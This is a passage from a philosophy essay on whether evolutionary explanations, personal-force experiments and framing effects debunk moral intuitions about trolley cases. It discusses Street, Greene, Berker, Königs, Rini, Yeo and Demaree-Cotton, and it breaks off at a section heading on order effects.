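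She does not think that genes determine our moral judgments directly. A belief such as "one ought to help those who help you" is probably not heritable. What selection shaped was a set of more basic tendencies, such as an unreflective pull towards feeding one's young, and these tendencies then influenced the judgments that people made once they had language and could reflect. Street admits that the details are speculative, and she offers a conditional argument about what would follow if the evolutionary facts were roughly like this:

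1. Natural selection has greatly influenced the content of our evaluative judgments.
2. Realists say that evaluative truths are independent of our attitudes, so they must either deny or assert a relation between those truths and the effects of selection.
3. If there is no relation, most of our evaluative judgments are probably off track.
4. If there is a relation, realists have to say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise evaluative truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.
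5. So realists have no acceptable account of how selection is related to evaluative truth.

Street compares step 3 to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. One objection is that reflection corrects for evolution's influence, as a compass and steering correct for the wind. If that were right, Mara's hour of thought might have freed her second verdict from the influence that produced her first.

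Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal. But she denies that it gives us an independent check on them, because we can assess an evaluative judgment only by relying on other evaluative judgments. If selection distorted most of those judgments too, we are only testing doubtful judgments against each other. Mara, for instance, rejected the idea that touch matters because wobbling the handrail seemed no better to her than shoving the man. She used one intuition to correct another, and tested neither against anything that selection could not have affected.

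Step 4 concerns the idea that selection tracked the truth. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that humans might have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for their speed. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. She prefers what she calls the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgments helped our ancestors by connecting their circumstances to useful responses. Just as a reflex makes us pull a hand away from a hot surface, the judgment that we should return favours leads us to help those who have helped us, which brings the benefits of cooperation. Those benefits explain why the judgment spread without our having to assume that it is true.

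Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to a tracking relation are flawed, and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma at this point. But to show that tracking is the better explanation, realists would need to show what moral truth adds to it. Moral truth seems to add nothing if ancestors who returned favours would have prospered whether or not returning them was right.

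A realist could instead say that our judgments match the truth without having tracked it. Suppose that survival is good. Creatures that value survival are more likely to survive, so selection will lead them to value something good, even though its goodness plays no part in the process. This would explain the match without a coincidence, but only if we assume that survival is good, which is one of the judgments whose reliability is in question. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism also succeeds without tracking, but faces a different version of the dilemma.

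Street adds that her argument does not depend on the cause being evolution. The same dilemma arises for any influence that is extensive enough to threaten most of our values and that science can explain without mentioning evaluative truth. If upbringing and culture mattered much more than selection, realists would have to say how those influences are related to the truth.

### Joyce's argument

Street's argument is about the content of our moral judgments. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whose *The Evolution of Morality* appeared in the same year, is associated with an argument about our capacity to make them. *Evolutionary Debunking and the Folk/Theoretical Distinction* (Scarfone 2024) illustrates the difference by imagining two groups of early hominids, one that made moral judgments of any kind and one that made none. If the first group left more descendants, selection may have favoured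 the capacity itself. That would cast doubt even on judgments whose content never helped anyone to survive, so Singer could not defend benevolence by pointing out that it was useless to our ancestors.

Scarfone notes that Joyce targets every attempt to justify moral judgments, whereas Street targets only realism. But Joyce also describes a modest kind of debunking on which a belief can regain its justification. In Scarfone's example, you learn that you believe Mercury is the closest planet to the Sun only because someone hypnotised you. You should then regard the belief as unjustified, but you can check it by a better method. Astronomers can observe planets without relying on the hypnotist's suggestion, but in ethics it is difficult to say what the better method would be.

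### Can the selective argument stay selective?

Berker objects to Singer and Greene that consequentialist intuitions are also products of evolution, directly or indirectly. If having evolved is enough to discredit an intuition, the intuition that we should save the greater number is discredited too. Singer therefore needs to show that evolution affected deontological and consequentialist intuitions in relevantly different ways.

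According to Kahane, this selective use of evolution faces a deeper problem. Singer's argument, like any argument that the source of a belief is off-track, assumes an objective moral truth. But Street's argument applies to that assumption, and it leads to scepticism about values in general, not just about partiality or close-range violence. Kahane concludes that selective evolutionary debunking is incompatible with Joyce and Street's more sweeping argument. Singer would have to show what is wrong with the sweeping argument without also giving partialists and deontologists a defence.

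According to Sidgwick's axiom, everyone's good is equally important from the point of view of the universe. Hauskeller accepts this, but only because he thinks nobody's good has any importance from that point of view. Since the axiom is consistent with nobody's good mattering, it cannot support benevolence by itself. A utilitarian also needs the premise that people's good matters, or at least that their suffering is bad.

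The premise that pain is bad is one of the easiest to explain by natural selection. As Street points out, a creature that enjoyed the sensation of its bones breaking would have been unlikely to reproduce. She considers a realist who replies that pain is bad by definition, because a sensation counts as pain only if we are inclined to want it to stop. But then pain's badness depends partly on our attitude towards it, which realists deny.

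Kahane turns this into a dilemma for de Lazari-Radek and Singer. If their evolutionary argument against partiality succeeds, they must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad. If they can defend that conviction, their argument against partiality fails. For example, they might say that anyone who has been in pain can tell that it is bad, but a parent might say with equal confidence that she can tell that her child has a special claim on her.

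A parallel dilemma concerns prudence, the principle that each of us has reason to pursue our own good. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves. If that debunks Mara's belief that her own good gives her a reason to act, it is hard to see how she can keep the belief that everyone's good gives her one, because everyone includes her. If careful reasoning can support benevolence even though benevolence is built from evolved concerns, it can presumably support prudence too.

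De Lazari-Radek and Singer can partly escape this problem by keeping the idea that each person's good matters and saying that the evolutionary argument debunks only the extra weight we give to ourselves and our families. Their best argument is that this extra weight is easy to explain by selection, while impartiality is very hard to explain that way, because a disposition to sacrifice oneself for strangers as readily as for one's children would soon have disappeared.

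This argument shows that impartial benevolence was probably not an adaptation, but it might still come from a source that doesn't track moral truth. It could be an extension of evolved sympathy to strangers, or it could come from culture. Singer attributes many people's intuitions about abortion and euthanasia to nearly two thousand years of Christian influence, and Christianity also teaches people to love their neighbours. Singer proposes instead that people arrived at impartiality through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful for other things. That may be true, but the lack of an adaptive explanation does not establish it.

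Even if the evolutionary argument undermined partiality but not benevolence, it would not settle the footbridge case. A deontologist can agree that the man's good matters exactly as much as each workman's and still hold that pushing him infringes his rights. Singer thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the two trolley cases, but that is a moral claim and not a finding about evolution.

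### Inferences from folk judgments

Scarfone proposes a narrower role for evolutionary debunking that bears on the value of reflection. He starts from a reply to the global argument made by Parfit and William FitzPatrick, among others. They accept that our mental capacities evolved but point out that training lets us use them in new ways. Physicists, for example, can reason accurately about quantum theory even though our ancestors never needed to. Philosophers might similarly learn to correct the distortions in their moral judgments.

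To explain how this could work, Scarfone borrows a distinction from the sciences. People acquire a folk physics and a folk biology without formal instruction, and both are full of gaps and contradictions. Scientists make their assumptions explicit, test them and often abandon them. Scarfone thinks we likewise have folk moral judgments, such as that hurting people merely for fun is wrong, and that we can form theoretical moral judgments by studying and criticising the folk ones.

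He rejects two ways of using the distinction. If evolution debunked only folk judgments, we would lose too much, since folk judgments include many of the moral beliefs that seem most secure. If it also debunked theoretical judgments, because they start from folk ones, the argument would be hard to limit to morality. Our ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones also evolved, so debunkers might have to distrust their own reasoning. They could say that only moral capacities are affected, but then they would need empirical evidence of what makes those capacities special.

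Scarfone therefore concludes that evolution leaves a theoretical moral judgment unjustified if someone infers it merely from folk judgments. For example, a philosopher might notice that people think hurting others for fun is wrong no matter what anyone believes, and conclude that moral facts are independent of our minds. Another might treat a common-sense moral claim as more certain than any argument against it. Scarfone objects that both philosophers preserve folk judgments without giving theory a chance to correct them.

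The proposal leaves reflection in a weaker position than it first appears. People can think hard about a case without any training in moral philosophy, as Mara did, so the folk–theoretical distinction differs from the one between intuition and reflection. Her reflective verdict also seems to depend heavily on folk judgments, including her reactions to the loop and the handrail and her belief that five deaths are worse than one. If she inferred it from those judgments alone, it is unjustified on Scarfone's view, however long she spent on it.

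Scarfone thinks that theory needs some independent source of information, and he compares folk morality to a faulty speedometer. A driver can work out the car's speed from the engine's revolutions and the size of the tyres, and then see how far off the speedometer was. He suggests that a non-moral faculty might play the same role in ethics, but he leaves identifying it to future work. If Street is right that we can assess evaluative judgments only by using other evaluative judgments, there may be no such faculty. Scarfone's argument still gives Mara a reason not to accept her first reactions as fixed points, but not a way to replace them with anything better.

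### When there is no truth to miss

All these arguments change if moral truth depends on our attitudes. Street compares evolution's influence on our values to wind pushing a boat bound for Bermuda. The wind is a problem because Bermuda's location doesn't depend on where the boat is blown. If values come from attitudes, there is no such fixed destination. Street herself escapes the dilemma this way. On her antirealist view, valuing came first. Creatures valued things because those that did so tended to survive, and evaluative truths are a function of the resulting attitudes.

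This does not make every attitude correct. Street illustrates this with a constructivist theory on which a person has a reason to do something if her judgment that she has that reason would survive in reflective equilibrium, after she had tested all her evaluative judgments against each other. Suppose a man thinks he has reason to treat members of another group worse than his own. If that judgment would not survive comparison with his other values, he is mistaken by his own standards. He is mistaken because the judgment conflicts with those values, not because hostility to outsiders may once have helped his ancestors.

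Suppose Mara is a realist and becomes convinced that selection produced her horror at pushing the man regardless of whether pushing is wrong. She should then stop treating the horror as evidence that it is wrong. But selection explains at least as easily why she is convinced that the workmen's deaths would be bad. Unless she can find a relevant difference between the horror and the conviction, she has no more reason to trust her second verdict than her first.

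Now suppose she accepts the constructivist theory. The evolutionary story explains how she came to feel horror at close-range killing, but it doesn't show whether the horror would survive a comparison with her other values. To find out, she has to consider what the horror is about. She might discover that she objects to using force on someone who has not agreed to it, and that this objection fits with much else she cares about. In that case, her first verdict could be right even if every detail of Singer's explanation is correct.

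She might instead discover that she would feel much less horror at dropping the man through a trapdoor from a mile away, and that she does not want her moral judgments to depend on distance. That would give her a reason to discount the horror, but the reason would come from her own view about distance, and she could have found it without knowing anything about evolution.

The same holds for her partiality towards her brother. If she also wants to be impartial, she has a conflict to resolve, but she would have had it before she learned any biology. If she doesn't want to be impartial, the evolutionary explanation gives her no reason to care about him less.

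## The argument that intuitions respond to irrelevant features

Some debunkers argue that we should discount an intuition if it depends on a feature that shouldn't affect our moral verdicts, such as distance. They don't need a theory of where the intuition came from. Berker calls this the argument from morally irrelevant factors, and considers it the best argument that Greene and Singer have against deontological intuitions.

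Berker first rejects some weaker arguments. One is that deontological intuitions are unreliable simply because they are emotional. He replies that many philosophers regard emotions as a way of discerning what matters, and that a debunker has to show why this view is wrong. Another is that emotional processes rely on crude shortcuts in other areas, so they probably do in ethics too. But psychologists can identify a bad shortcut in reasoning about probability because they already know the right answers, and in ethics those are in dispute. Greene agrees that these arguments fail as deductions but still thinks that emotional shortcuts are more likely to respond to the wrong things.

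In Berker's reconstruction, the better argument has two premises and two conclusions:

- P1: The emotional processing behind deontological intuitions responds to whatever makes a dilemma personal.
- P2: Whatever makes a dilemma personal is morally irrelevant.
- C1: So this emotional processing responds to morally irrelevant factors.
- C2: So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

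Greene considers this a fair statement of his argument, except that he would weaken C2. He claims only that the evidence casts doubt on the reliability of deontological judgments but not of consequentialist ones. He and Singer both accept that P2 is a moral judgment that no experiment could establish. P1 is a claim about psychology, and its best support comes from a 2009 study by Greene's team.

### The personal-force experiments

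*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines personal force as force that a person's muscles generate and that directly affects the victim. Pushing someone with your hands or a pole involves personal force, but shooting him does not, because an explosion supplies the force.

The team recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them $3 each. Each participant read one version of the footbridge case, in which a bystander, Joe, can stop the trolley with the body of a workman wearing a heavy backpack. The text specified that Joe was too light to stop the trolley himself and had no time to remove the backpack. Participants said whether the act was morally acceptable and rated it on a nine-point scale. The paper reports 620 participants, but its four group sizes add up to 468. Greene later reported the percentages who said yes.

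| How Joe acts | Close to the man | Touches him | Personal force | Group size | Said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 72 | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | Yes | No | No | 160 | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 82 | 63% |

Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference to the ratings, but personal force did. Participants rated the pole version 0.40 standard deviations lower than the version with the nearby switch. So the typical participant agreed with Mara that touch does not matter, but was affected by personal force, which is closely related to touch.

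Critics of trolley experiments often suspect that participants do not believe the story. Someone might reject pushing the man because she doubts that a body would stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues asked participants to suspend disbelief and excluded 31 who said they could not or would not. They asked the rest how likely it was that Joe's act would turn out as described, better, or worse in real life. People who thought a worse outcome more likely gave lower ratings, but the effect of personal force remained after the team adjusted for these expectations. According to Greene, the same adjustment shrinks the gap between the ordinary switch and footbridge cases by only about 10 per cent.

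Berker cites these expectations as a rival explanation that Greene's team had found without realising it. Greene rightly replies that the team had measured and controlled for them. Berker also suspects that some participants imagined the man fighting back and endangering Joe, which is a risk if Joe pushes him but hardly if Joe opens a trapdoor. Participants' answers to the question about worse outcomes should have reflected at least part of that worry.

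The team repeated the result with a different story, in which saving five drowning swimmers requires getting a passenger, who cannot swim, off a speedboat. The 91 participants used a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Average ratings were 2.28 for pushing him by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he fell off the back. Participants judged the killing less harshly when it involved no personal force, but their average rating was still below "permissible".

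Another experiment, with 366 participants, tested whether personal force matters when the harm is a side effect. In one version, Joe has to run along a narrow footbridge to reach a switch and will knock a man to his death on the way. In another, he has to deliberately push the man out of his way. The other two versions are Thomson's loop, where the workman's body stops the trolley, and a loop where a heavy weight behind him stops it. Participants rated the deliberate push significantly lower than each of the other three, which did not differ significantly from one another. The researchers, quoted in The Psychologist, summarized the result by saying that "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur". They left open whether throwing something at a person, or pulling him, would count as personal force.

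These results support a limited version of P1. If everyone who would accept using the pole would also accept using the nearby trapdoor switch, the percentages imply that, out of 100 people, about 33 would accept both acts, 26 would accept only using the switch, and 41 would reject both. Personal force decides the verdict for the 26. The 41 must also be responding to something else, so showing that personal force is irrelevant would not discredit their verdicts.

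### What do the intuitions respond to?

Berker's first worry is that nobody has identified the features that trigger deontological verdicts. Greene's original definition of a personal dilemma failed on Kamm's case of a revolving tray that crushes a bystander. Kamm had devised the case as a counterexample to Thomson's solution to the trolley problem, a solution that had inspired Greene's definition. Berker therefore expects that describing the triggering features will be about as hard as solving the trolley problem.

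The 2009 results fit the tray case better than the old definition did. Swinging a tray into someone seems to involve personal force, because you are pushing a rigid object against him. But the bystander's death is a side effect, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there. Participants were relatively tolerant of personal force combined with a side-effect death when Joe collided with the man on the narrow footbridge, so they would probably be tolerant of it here too.

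Berker, however, has in mind cases where Joe gets the man off the bridge by brandishing a knife, threatening his family or tricking him into stepping backwards. If people condemn these acts as strongly as pushing, personal force does not explain why. Greene replies that such cases do not threaten his results, because he never claimed that personal force is the only thing people object to. This is a good defence of the experiments, but it weakens the argument against deontology. P1 is about deontological intuitions in general, and as Berker points out, deontologists also object to lying, coercion and breaking promises, which can all be done without personal force.

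Researchers can also easily misidentify the feature that an intuition responds to. Greene and his student Jay Musen found that people feel less obliged to help those who are far away, and distance seems as irrelevant as personal force. But as Königs (2020) notes in *Experimental ethics, intuitions, and morally irrelevant factors*, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann later traced the effect to factors that tend to accompany distance, including how directly people learn of the need, whether the victims belong to their group, and how effective their help would be. Greene answers that at least some of these factors are irrelevant too. The effectiveness of help is surely relevant, though, so a person who seems biased by distance may partly be responding to a good reason.

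### Is the feature really irrelevant?

Even if psychologists found the right feature, Berker worries that P2 might no longer seem true. He accepts that it makes no moral difference whether someone kills with bare hands or from a distance. But he accuses Greene of switching between two descriptions of how the dilemmas differ. When Greene sorted his original dilemmas, he asked whether the act would create a new threat of serious bodily harm or deflect an existing one. When he argued that the difference was irrelevant, he described it as how "up close and personal" the harm was. It is much less obvious that creating a new threat is morally the same as deflecting one.

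Greene thinks this worry is about P1. If people are responding to a morally relevant feature that accompanies personal force, the experimenters have misidentified the cause. He points to the pole and nearby switch cases, which his team matched closely. In both, Joe stands near the man, does not touch him, and kills him in order to use his body. Greene says that any difference between the two acts besides personal force will not be morally relevant.

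For this pair of cases, Greene's reply seems right. The man has not agreed to fall through a trapdoor or to let Joe push him, so Mara could not appeal to his consent or his rights to justify treating the acts differently. If she would accept the trapdoor but not the pole, she should probably change one of her verdicts.

But the deliberate push scored lowest because it combined personal force with intention, and many philosophers think intention matters. According to the doctrine of double effect, harming someone as a means is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. Greene acknowledges that philosophers consider this distinction highly relevant, but he suspects that people draw it only because of how their brains represent actions. He has promised to argue for this elsewhere. Königs thinks intention is less clearly irrelevant than personal force. Mara could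 therefore agree with Greene about personal force and still think it wrong to use the man as a means, but she would then have to condemn dropping him through the trapdoor as well as pushing him.

### Do consequentialist verdicts miss something?

Berker's third worry is that C2 does not follow from C1. A defect in deontological intuitions favours consequentialist intuitions only if the latter lack similar defects, and a judgment can go wrong by ignoring relevant features as well as by responding to irrelevant ones. A deontologist could say that someone who approves of pushing the man ignores the separateness of persons. On this view, the five workmen's survival does not compensate the man for his death, because none of the benefit goes to him. If that is right, Mara's hour of reflection led her to disregard a relevant feature that she had first responded to.

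Königs adds that when an irrelevant feature makes someone switch from one verdict to another, it affects both verdicts. Suppose someone condemns using the pole, which involves personal force, but accepts using the trapdoor, which does not. Both verdicts depend equally on whether personal force is used. If personal force is irrelevant, she has made a mistake, but the experiment does not show which verdict is wrong. She could become consistent by accepting both killings or by condemning both.

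Greene thinks the intuitive response is at fault when people judge the pole and trapdoor versions of the trolley case differently. People who reason about consequences count the deaths, and the number is the same in both versions, so their reasoning cannot explain the difference. He adds that people can always explain their consequentialist answers but often cannot explain their deontological ones. He and Joe Paxton also found that participants gave more consequentialist answers to moral dilemmas after taking the cognitive reflection test. Greene infers that they had learned from its tricky questions to distrust their intuitions.

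This is a reasonable argument about which process is sensitive to personal force, though its strength depends on Greene's dual-process theory, which he has since partly revised. But even if he is right about the process, ignoring personal force does not make a method of judgment accurate. Someone who always sacrificed the oldest person present would also ignore the difference between a pole and a trapdoor. Greene concedes that consequentialist thinking could be completely wrong, and deontological thinking generally right but imperfectly carried out by our intuitions. He therefore relies on a broader claim, which he later called the No Cognitive Miracles Principle, that automatic responses are unlikely to cope with unfamiliar problems.

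### Brain scans and juries

Berker's most pressing worry is that the brain data contribute nothing to the argument. If we delete the word "emotional" from P1 and C1, the argument is just as plausible. It would not matter if the same part of the brain produced both kinds of verdict, as long as the deontological ones responded to an irrelevant feature. In Berker's view, the argument depends on Greene's armchair claim about which feature people respond to and on a moral intuition that this feature is irrelevant.

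Greene answers with an example about juries, in notes that he describes as work in progress. Research indicates that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in capital cases. Nobody can conclude from this alone that the decisions are unfair. That takes a moral premise, that juries ought to treat race as irrelevant. With the premise added, it follows that at least some of the decisions are unfair. The premise does not come from science, but without the research we would not have known that it applied. Greene's argument about trolleys has the same form:

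- Finding: Personal force strongly influences people's verdicts in trolley cases.
- Moral premise: Personal force is irrelevant to whether such acts are acceptable.
- Conclusion: These verdicts are at least somewhat unreliable.

The analogy rebuts the charge that Greene relies on armchair reasoning. Personal force can affect a person's judgment without their knowing it, just as race can affect the vote of a juror who sincerely denies it. Mara could not have learned by introspection how other people would respond to a pole and a trapdoor, and she might have been wrong even about herself.

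However, the personal-force study used paper and pencil, so this shows that behavioural research can matter, whereas Berker objected to neuroscience. Greene accepts that nothing in his argument is essentially neuroscientific, and says that brain data matter only because they support the dual-process theory. Berker allows that brain data can suggest what to test. If a brain region responds differently to intentional and unintentional acts in non-moral tasks, and is also active in certain dilemmas, researchers might test whether intention explains people's verdicts on those dilemmas. Once they had identified the feature, they would still have to decide whether it matters morally, and the scans could not help with that. The two philosophers therefore disagree less about neuroscience than the tone of their exchange suggests.

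The philosopher T. M. Scanlon pointed out to Greene another difference. Everyone in the discussion already opposes racism, so the jury finding only shows them where racism is operating and does not challenge their values. Greene replies by imagining someone who is convinced that God would never let the jurors of his state be unfair. But this person is mostly mistaken about jurors, and correcting him need not change his values.

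Greene's other example answers Scanlon better. A half-brother and half-sister in Britain met as adults and fell in love. Greene supposes both have been sterilised and their relationship harms nobody. He says people are averse to incest because it gave our ancestors' children genetic diseases. If an act's past harms do not make it wrong when it is harmless now, the aversion is not a good reason to condemn this couple. Someone who first found the relationship immoral might change her mind, although Greene admits there could be another justification for condemning it.

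The jury analogy fails where Greene moves from unreliable verdicts to a preference for consequentialism. When race has influenced a trial, a court can re-examine the evidence to see whether the jury was too harsh or too lenient. In the footbridge case, we have no comparable evidence and can only consult further moral judgments. Moreover, people respond to racial bias by trying to remove the influence of race while leaving the rest of the trial as it was, not by telling jurors to ignore whether the defendant is guilty. By analogy, we should remove the influence of personal force from our judgments about the footbridge and keep any objection that survives, such as the objection to using the man as a means.

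Sometimes it is clear which verdict we should give up. Singer argues that we must save a child drowning in front of us, that distance is irrelevant, and that we must therefore help distant people who are starving. Königs suggests that this may be a successful argument of the same general kind, because surely nobody would restore consistency by letting the child drown. The footbridge case is different because many people would condemn both the push and the trapdoor.

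### Do general intuitions outrank particular ones?

P2 is itself a general intuition, about a kind of feature rather than a single case. Königs uses this to pose a dilemma for debunkers. If general intuitions already have more authority than case intuitions, a debunker can reject the footbridge verdict whenever it conflicts with a plausible general principle, and showing that the verdict responds to personal force adds little. If general intuitions have no special authority, a debunker cannot simply use P2 to reject the verdicts that conflict with it. Someone who is sure that pushing is worse than using a trapdoor could conclude instead that personal force matters.

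Königs mentions a third possibility, that case intuitions outrank general ones, and associates it with philosophers such as Kamm. He observes that arguments from irrelevance would not work at all on that view. But even Kamm says that a principle derived from cases must also express a plausible value when considered on its own, and it is hard to think of one that would make muscular force important.

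The dilemma limits Greene's argument but may not defeat it. P2 could prevail even if general intuitions don't always have priority. Almost everyone finds it obvious that personal force is irrelevant, and many people stop preferring the trapdoor to the pole once they see what their preference depends on. If so, the general intuition is stronger than the intuition about the cases in this conflict. The finding would also be useful to someone who gave priority to general intuitions, because she might not otherwise notice that her verdicts violate P2.

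However, giving priority to general intuitions would not necessarily favour consequentialism. Deontologists also have general intuitions, such as that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss, and Königs finds such intuitions plausible in their own right. Not all philosophers accept that case intuitions deserve a lower status. *Intuitions, Experiments, and Armchairs* (2014) defends them against three empirical arguments for giving them no weight, one of which appeals to debunking explanations.

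### Rini's regress

In 2016 the philosopher Regina Rini asked how debunkers can trust judgments like P2, which have psychological causes of their own. Yeo (2020), in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, sets out her challenge and tries to answer it. In outline, it runs like this:

1. A debunker claims that the process behind certain moral judgments does not track moral truth.
2. To support this claim, the debunker relies on other moral judgments.
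3. If those judgments resemble the debunked ones, the debunker has reason to doubt them too.
4. To check them, the debunker has to show that the process behind them does track moral truth, which requires still more moral judgments, and so on without end.

Rini compares this to testing whether a cat can recognise spiders. It seems we can't run the test unless we can already tell which objects are spiders. Berker anticipated the problem in a footnote, where he imagined scientists scanning people's brains while they judge whether a factor is relevant, then scanning them again while they judge the factors behind those judgments, and so on.

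Yeo mainly discusses a different debunking argument, based on the finding that people's verdicts on Thomson's loop case depend on what they read beforehand. To debunk these verdicts, he says, we need not know which of them is right. Suppose one box holds a spider, another holds a ball of dust, and a cat always pounces when it sees a spider. If the cat goes for each box half the time, we can conclude that it cannot tell the spider from the dust, even if we don't know which box holds the spider. We only have to assume that the spider stays where it is. Similarly, a debunker only has to assume that the rightness of an act does not change with the order in which people read about cases. Yeo thinks we can know this from our concept of morality, without generalising from verdicts on particular acts.

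Greene can use only part of this reply. He does not need to know whether pushing the man is right, as long as he can assume that pushing and using the trapdoor are morally alike. But this assumption is harder to derive from the concept of morality than the assumption that reading order is irrelevant. Someone who thought that moral truth depended on reading order would seem not to understand what morality is, while someone who thinks pushing is worse than using a trapdoor may be mistaken but still seems to understand what "worse" means.

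Yeo has another reply that is more useful to Greene. If the debunked judgments have a specific flaw, we have reason to suspect that flaw in similar judgments, but no reason to demand proof that they are free of every possible flaw. If we had to meet that standard, we would never accept any argument. Greene therefore needs to ask only whether personal force distorts our judgment that personal force is irrelevant. It does not seem to, since people make that judgment while comparing acts that involve personal force with acts that do not. The judgment might have some other flaw, but Greene's evidence against the footbridge verdict would not be a reason to think so.

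Yeo also argues that a regress would weaken a debunking argument without destroying it. Suppose a debunker's justification for the claim that a process is off-track rises by an amount *x*. Let *D* be the fraction of this gain that counts against the debunked judgments, *S* the fraction of the resulting doubt that spreads to the judgments supporting the claim, and *B* the fraction of that doubt that returns to the claim itself. The debunker's net gain is then

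*x* − *xDSB* = *x*(1 − *DSB*).

The gain disappears entirely only if all three fractions equal 1. If *x* is 0.1, *D* is 0.5, *S* is 0.7 and *B* is 1, the debunker loses 0.035 and keeps 0.065. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody knows how to measure the fractions in a real case. Smaller fractions preserve more of the gain, but a smaller *D* also means that the argument does less damage to its target, and a smaller *B* means that the supporting judgments provide less support, so a debunker should most want *S* to be small.

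For Mara, *S* depends on why she thinks personal force is irrelevant. If she thinks so because wobbling the handrail and opening a trapdoor feel about as bad to her as shoving, she is relying on the same sort of reaction she is being asked to distrust, and much of the doubt will spread. If she finds it self-evident that using one's muscles cannot make a killing worse, less of the doubt will spread.

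## Framing, order and priming effects

Greene's argument about personal force needs a moral premise that some people would reject. But some influences on moral judgment are not part of the case, such as the wording of the story, the cases someone read before it, or a bad smell in the room. Hardly anyone thinks these can make an act right or wrong. If a person would accept an act under one description and condemn it under another that means the same, at least one of the verdicts is mistaken.

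### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Sinnott-Armstrong uses such influences against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without any support from inference. He calls them framing effects, a term that covers order as well as wording. Demaree-Cotton (2016), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they are not justified without confirmation by inference.
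2. Moral intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects influence them.
3. Framing effects influence our moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to be aware of this influence.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions are not justified without confirmation by inference.

The conclusion allows Mara to keep an intuition if she can support it with her other beliefs. However, Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, point out that such support may be hard to find, since Sinnott-Armstrong himself thinks we cannot begin to reason about a moral problem without relying on intuitions. If the supporting beliefs need confirmation too, Mara faces something like Rini's regress.

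Demaree-Cotton accepts step 1 for the sake of argument but thinks step 2 is too strong, since our eyesight also has a margin of error and we do not conclude that we should never believe what we see. She therefore changes step 2 to say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is sufficiently likely to determine them. She counts a belief as determined by framing if the person would have held an inconsistent belief if the frame alone had been different. Step 3 must now say that framing is sufficiently likely to determine intuitions in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong names no exact threshold, but he says a belief is unjustified if the believer should give it a 45 per cent chance of being false. The amended argument therefore depends on how large framing effects are.

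### Shifted ratings and reversed verdicts

Psychologists often ask participants to rate an act on a scale and report the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But a large *d* does not mean that anyone has switched from judging the act wrong to judging it permissible, or the reverse.

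Suppose 100 people rate an act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), where 4 is neutral. Under one wording, 50 of them choose 5 and 50 choose 6, so the average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Under another wording, each person would rate the act one point higher, making the average 6.5. The effect is very large, with *d* = (6.5 − 5.5)/0.5 = 2, but all 100 people think the act is bad under both wordings.

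Conversely, many people can change their verdict even when *d* is small. Suppose 40 people always choose 1, 40 always choose 7, and the other 20 move from 3 to 5. Then *d* is only about 0.15, but a fifth of the group has switched from calling the act good to calling it bad.

Demaree-Cotton counts reversals by comparing the percentages of people who give a particular verdict in each condition. In a study by Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man sells a car that he knows may soon break down, and lies about it to the buyer. Of the participants who first read the version with a stranger as the buyer, 88 per cent judged the lie worse if told to a friend, compared with 66 per cent of those who read about the friend first. Demaree-Cotton infers that a participant had a 22 per cent chance of giving a different answer in the other order. Averaging the significant effects in the studies she reviewed, she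 finds that about 80 per cent of verdicts would have stayed the same.

McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, object that a gap between two groups does not show how many individuals would change their minds. If 60 per cent of people approve of an act under one wording and 40 per cent under another, perhaps 20 people in every 100 would switch from approval to disapproval, or perhaps 40 would switch that way and 20 the other way. Demaree-Cotton's method assumes that nobody moves against the trend, so her 80 per cent is the largest share of verdicts that could be stable.

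The better method is to give the same person both frames. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects* and concluded that the results strengthen the case against some moral judgments.

A stable verdict may still be wrong, since a person can make the same mistake under every description. Demaree-Cotton treats 80 per cent stability as 80 per cent reliability, which ignores these mistakes but also overstates the errors due to framing. Someone whose verdict depends on the frame is right under one of the two frames, so if 20 per cent of people are like this and the frames are equally common, framing accounts for errors in only 10 per cent of verdicts.

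### Wording

The best-known wording effect comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's disease problem of 1981. Participants imagined that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent of participants chose the certain programme. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under it, only 22 per cent chose it.

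McDonald and colleagues combined results from 109 articles on effects of this kind, with 49,564 participants in total. In studies that gave each group a different wording, the average effect was *d* = 0.50. But small studies with weak results were missing, probably because journals had not published them. When the team adjusted for the missing studies by estimating their results, the average fell to 0.22.

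Even the corrected figure comes mostly from one kind of problem. The original disease problem supplied 116 of the effect sizes, close variants supplied 91, and other scenarios supplied only 36. Demaree-Cotton left the disease problem out of her review because participants say which programme they favour, not which is morally right. They also have to weigh a certain outcome against a gamble, and many people may have no settled view about that. The result gives Mara good reason to distrust her first reaction to a choice between risky policies, but much weaker reason to distrust her horror at pushing someone off a bridge.

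### Order

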